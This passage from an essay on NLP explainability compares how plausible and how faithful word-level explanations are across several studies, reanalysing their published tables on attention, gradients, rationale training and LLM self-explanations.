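Mihaila and colleagues say that their method makes explanations more faithful, but they scored it only against words that people had marked. On 50 film-review sentences, it reached an AUC of 0.681, against 0.665 for Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the model's internals. That is a small difference in plausibility, and the comparison does not show which method better identified what the classifier used. The design may also favour highlights that look like human ones, because the label-changing variants mask strong sentiment words first.

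### Is a sufficient rationale an informative one?

Kamp and colleagues question whether sufficiency measures what its name suggests, even setting aside the problem of broken text. They used human rationales and fine-tuned four small language models on tasks that included sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. They expected rationales with low, and therefore good, sufficiency scores to belong to texts that the models classified correctly.

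They mostly found no such link, and sometimes found the reverse. When a BERT model detected arguments on unfamiliar topics, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest, even though high scores were supposed to be bad. GPT-Neo showed a similar pattern on another task, with a gap of 75 points, while ModernBERT showed almost no gap. They conclude that the score reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

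The formula probably accounts for part of this result. Kamp and colleagues appear to use the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. A score of 0.6 then requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, which in a two-label task means that the prediction was right. A score of −0.6 requires that probability to be at most 0.4, which means that the prediction was wrong. Strongly positive scores would therefore go with right predictions and strongly negative scores with wrong ones, as they observed, whatever the rationale contains.

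Their broader point holds without that result. On the same human rationales, BERT's average sufficiency was above zero across the tasks and ModernBERT's was generally below zero. A negative score means the model was more confident with the rationale alone. In their example from a film review, "the greatest family-oriented" got a higher probability of "positive" than the full sentence did. Sufficiency therefore depends on the model as well as the text, so it can't establish that a set of words is good evidence in general.

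### Judgements and accuracy in the 2019 experiment

Vashishth and colleagues computed neither score on the samples their annotators judged, but they recorded whether each prediction was correct. Their table therefore allows a rough check on whether relevance judgements indicate how much a model depends on its attention weights. The comparison below is not in their paper and uses only sums and differences of their published percentages.

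| | IMDB | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights accepted, original weights | 84% | 98.5% |
| Highlights accepted, permuted weights | 12% | 22% |
| Fall in acceptance | 72 points | 76.5 points |
| Accuracy, original weights | 91% | 98% |
| Accuracy, permuted weights | 84% | 24% |
| Fall in accuracy | 7 points | 74 points |

Shuffling the weights made the highlights look almost equally bad on both tasks, but it made the predictions much less accurate on only one. With 100 samples in each condition, the margin of error for comparing the two tasks is about 13 points either way. The 4.5-point difference in acceptance is well within that margin, and the 67-point difference in accuracy is far outside it. Someone who saw only the judgements could not have told which task depended heavily on the weights. High agreement between the annotators wouldn't have helped, since the kappas were 0.84 and 0.82.

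In some of the permuted samples, the shuffled attention weights fell on words that annotators accepted. On bAbI, the model answered 43 per cent of these samples correctly (9.5 of 22), but only 19 per cent of those whose highlights annotators rejected (14.5 of 78). On IMDB, the figures were 79 per cent (9.5 of 12) and 85 per cent (74.5 of 88). Accuracy was therefore higher with relevant highlights on bAbI, while relevance made no visible difference on IMDB. The groups of 22 and 12 are small, but one would expect this pattern if only the bAbI model needed its attention weights.

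This check is limited to one type of model and two tasks. Guessing is easier on IMDB than on bAbI, which exaggerates the contrast. Accuracy depends only on the predicted label, so it doesn't change when the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. It is also an average over many texts, so it can't identify the reason for any one prediction.

More importantly, shuffling tests the attention weights, not the words. A review classifier might depend heavily on "terrible" and still perform about as well after the shuffle, because a recurrent network carries traces of "terrible" into the vectors of neighbouring words. The small fall on IMDB therefore doesn't show that the convincing words were irrelevant to the prediction. To find out, someone would have to delete the three highlighted words from each review, rerun the classifier, and compare the result with that of deleting three random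 words.

### Training a model on human rationales

Muscato and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same hate speech models. The table shows SRA, which fits the model's attention to the marked words, and MRP, which first trains the model to predict hidden parts of the rationale. Both used majority labels and the majority's marked words. Token F1 is the measure of plausibility.

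| Dataset | Method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | SRA | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.442 | 0.283 |
| HateXplain | MRP | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 | 0.652 | 0.145 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 | 0.430 | 0.108 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | 0.552 | 0.158 | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.284 |

On the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain, SRA scores better than MRP on every measure. On the English posts of HateXplain, SRA's highlights are more plausible, but removing them lowers the label's probability less than removing MRP's does. On the same posts, SRA scores better on ordinary sufficiency but worse on soft sufficiency, so which method is more faithful depends on the measure.

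Across all the versions in the paper's results, including those trained on the full spread of annotators' answers, token F1 and comprehensiveness have a correlation of 0.87 on HateBRXplain (nine versions) and 0.43 on HateXplain (ten versions), calculated from the published scores. With so few versions, the 0.43 could easily be chance. The two scores don't always rise together. For example, the method that Mathew and colleagues introduced with HateXplain reached a comprehensiveness of 0.424, slightly above SRA's 0.417, with a token F1 of only 0.411.

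Training on human rationales can raise plausibility without making the model rely on the marked words. SRA minimises the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = label penalty + 10 × rationale penalty

The rationale penalty grows with the squared difference between the model's attention and the human marks. But it applies to only one of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, each of which has its own set of attention weights. The software takes the highlights from that same head. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by moving that head's attention to "disappointed" while the other heads still used "Iran". Token F1 would rise even though the basis for the label had not changed.

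SRA's comprehensiveness shows that the highlighted words clearly affected its output, but it doesn't show that training on rationales caused the effect. Annotators often mark slurs in hateful posts, and a classifier would probably learn to use slurs from the labels alone. A version of the same model trained without rationales would help separate the two explanations, but the results don't include one.

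Kamp and colleagues found that training models on human rationales often didn't make the labels more accurate. It should have done so if the models had lacked the information in the rationales. Adding a penalty on attention raised the average F1 for the labels on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. The largest gain they point out was for BERT on arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, against 1 per cent on familiar ones. They suggest that where training doesn't help, the model may already have been using similar words, or training may have made it rely less on shortcuts that had been raising its score.

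Human ratings of faithfulness can't replace these measurements. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to judge, from the highlighted text and the predicted label, how well the highlights reflected what had influenced the model. For one post, four of the five gave the top score, even though the highlighted words included "if", "do" and "who". The raters may have been right, but they couldn't check their judgements using only the text and the label.

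### Words chosen by language models

Language models can name the words behind their predictions when prompted. Fayyaz and colleagues compared these prompted rationales with words chosen using attention and gradients. They measured plausibility as the F1 score between the chosen words and those people had marked. They measured faithfulness by masking the chosen words and recording the flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changed. The results below are for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and on short biographies, where the model had to identify the person's medical profession.

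| Words chosen by | e-SNLI, F1 | e-SNLI, labels changed | Biographies, F1 | Biographies, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.0 | 22.3% | 59.8 | 16.1% |
| Attention | 28.6 | 29.7% | 29.6 | 10.7% |
| Gradients | 44.6 | 45.0% | 41.7 | 15.2% |
| Gradients × input | 49.2 | 46.0% | 46.7 | 18.8% |
| Random choice | 26.5 | 28.3% | 22.0 | 0.9% |
| Human annotators | – | 51.0% | – | 22.3% |

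On the sentence pairs, the more plausible words mostly also have more effect on the prediction. On the biographies, the prompted words are by far the most plausible, yet masking them changes fewer labels than masking the words chosen by gradients × input. The difference is small. The percentages fit a total of 112 biographies, which would mean 21 changed labels for gradients × input and 18 for the prompted words. The other two models show the same pattern, with 19 against 10 for Mistral-7B and 19 against 16 for Llama-2-7B.

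The prompted words did worse than random ones on e-SNLI, and poor self-knowledge alone does not seem enough to explain this. Fayyaz and colleagues mention that the models sometimes gave the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. No method could mask more than its allotted number of words, but a prompted model could end up masking fewer. The F1 scores and flip rates also come from slightly different highlights, because the researchers asked for reasons for the true label when measuring F1 and for the predicted label when measuring flip rates.

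The last row gives the most direct evidence that convincing words often drive predictions. After fine-tuning, masking the words that people had marked changed at least as many labels as masking those chosen by any automatic method in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the exception being Mistral-7B on the biographies. Once a model has learned a task well, the words that people consider important often affect its predictions too, sometimes more than the words listed in the model's own explanations.

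This holds only if the model's label depends on the text. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave most sentence pairs in e-SNLI the same label, and masking every word changed none of its predictions, so no rationale could have scored well. But on the biographies, which the models already classified well, further training lowered the flip rate for gradients × input on Llama-3-8B from 28.8 to 18.8 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional cues, so it could do without the masked words.

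### Models that edit their own input

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) avoided broken text by having the models do the editing. Each model labelled a text, made a minimal edit intended to change that label, and then labelled the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the label changed. They measured plausibility as the share of the edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence.

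They tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Both measures rose with model size. For Qwen on film reviews, averaged over three ways of prompting, the smallest model changed its own label in 12 per cent of cases and the largest in 87 per cent. The share of edits on human-marked words rose from 30 to 59 per cent.

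Part of this rise may reflect general skill. Large models are better at writing and recognising favourable reviews, whether or not they can identify why they labelled the original unfavourable. Kalyvas and colleagues did not test whether another model's edits would change the label just as often. If so, a high flip rate would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

One version of the prompt raised plausibility without reliably raising faithfulness. It had the model first list the words that had caused its label and then edit only those. Compared with the basic prompt, this increased the share of edits on human-marked words in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The flip rate rose in 11 combinations and fell in 9. For the three largest Qwen models, it fell on both tasks, although the share of edits on human-marked words rose for all three.

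Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the structure of the prompt made the explanations look more human without bringing them closer to what drove the decision. Smaller edits could also explain the lower flip rates. Measured by edit distance, Qwen-32B changed about 26 per cent of each review with the basic prompt and about 10 per cent with the list. It may have listed the words that drove the decision but altered too few of them to change the label.

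The other evidence on self-explanations is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, language models predicted how another model would answer related questions, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong guesses. Larger models gave better explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models, so the effect of size may level off. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit self-explanations, partly because asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse. The explanation may then apply to a different prediction from the one the model would have made without the request.

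### Where the two rise together and where they part

Each row compares a more plausible option with a less plausible one, and gives the figure for the more plausible option first.

| Study and comparison | Plausibility | Effect on the model | Together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishth and colleagues, bAbI: original or permuted weights | 98.5% or 22% accepted | Accuracy 98% or 24% | Yes |
| Vashishth and colleagues, IMDB: original or permuted weights | 84% or 12% accepted | Accuracy 91% or 84% | Barely |
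| Muscato and colleagues, HateBRXplain: SRA or MRP | F1 0.745 or 0.552 | Comprehensiveness 0.454 or 0.158 | Yes |
| Muscato and colleagues, HateXplain: SRA or MRP | F1 0.651 or 0.504 | Comprehensiveness 0.417 or 0.479 | No, but yes on ordinary sufficiency |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, e-SNLI: gradients × input or prompting | F1 49.2 or 30.0 | 46.0% or 22.3% of labels changed | Yes |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, biographies: prompting or gradients × input | F1 59.8 or 46.7 | 16.1% or 18.8% of labels changed | No, by three texts |
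| Kalyvas and colleagues, film reviews: Qwen-72B or Qwen-1.5B | 59% or 30% of edits on marked words | 87% or 12% of labels changed | Yes |
| Kalyvas and colleagues, film reviews: Qwen-32B, listing words first or not | 60% or 43% of edits on marked words | 82% or 92% of labels changed | No |

When the more plausible option is less faithful, the gap is only moderate, and its size or meaning is in some doubt in each case. That is mildly encouraging for people who rely on plausible highlights. But these studies used ordinary datasets, where a model can usually do well by using the same evidence as a person. The result was less encouraging in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, where the data contained planted shortcuts.

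Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a classifier relies on sensible words in 95 reviews out of 100, and the highlights in those reviews have a comprehensiveness of 0.45. In the other five it relies on "Iran", but the highlighted word is "disappointed", which scores 0.04. The average is still 0.43, so nobody would notice the fault from that figure, nor would annotators who found all 100 highlights convincing. Someone could find it by checking the reviews with the lowest scores.
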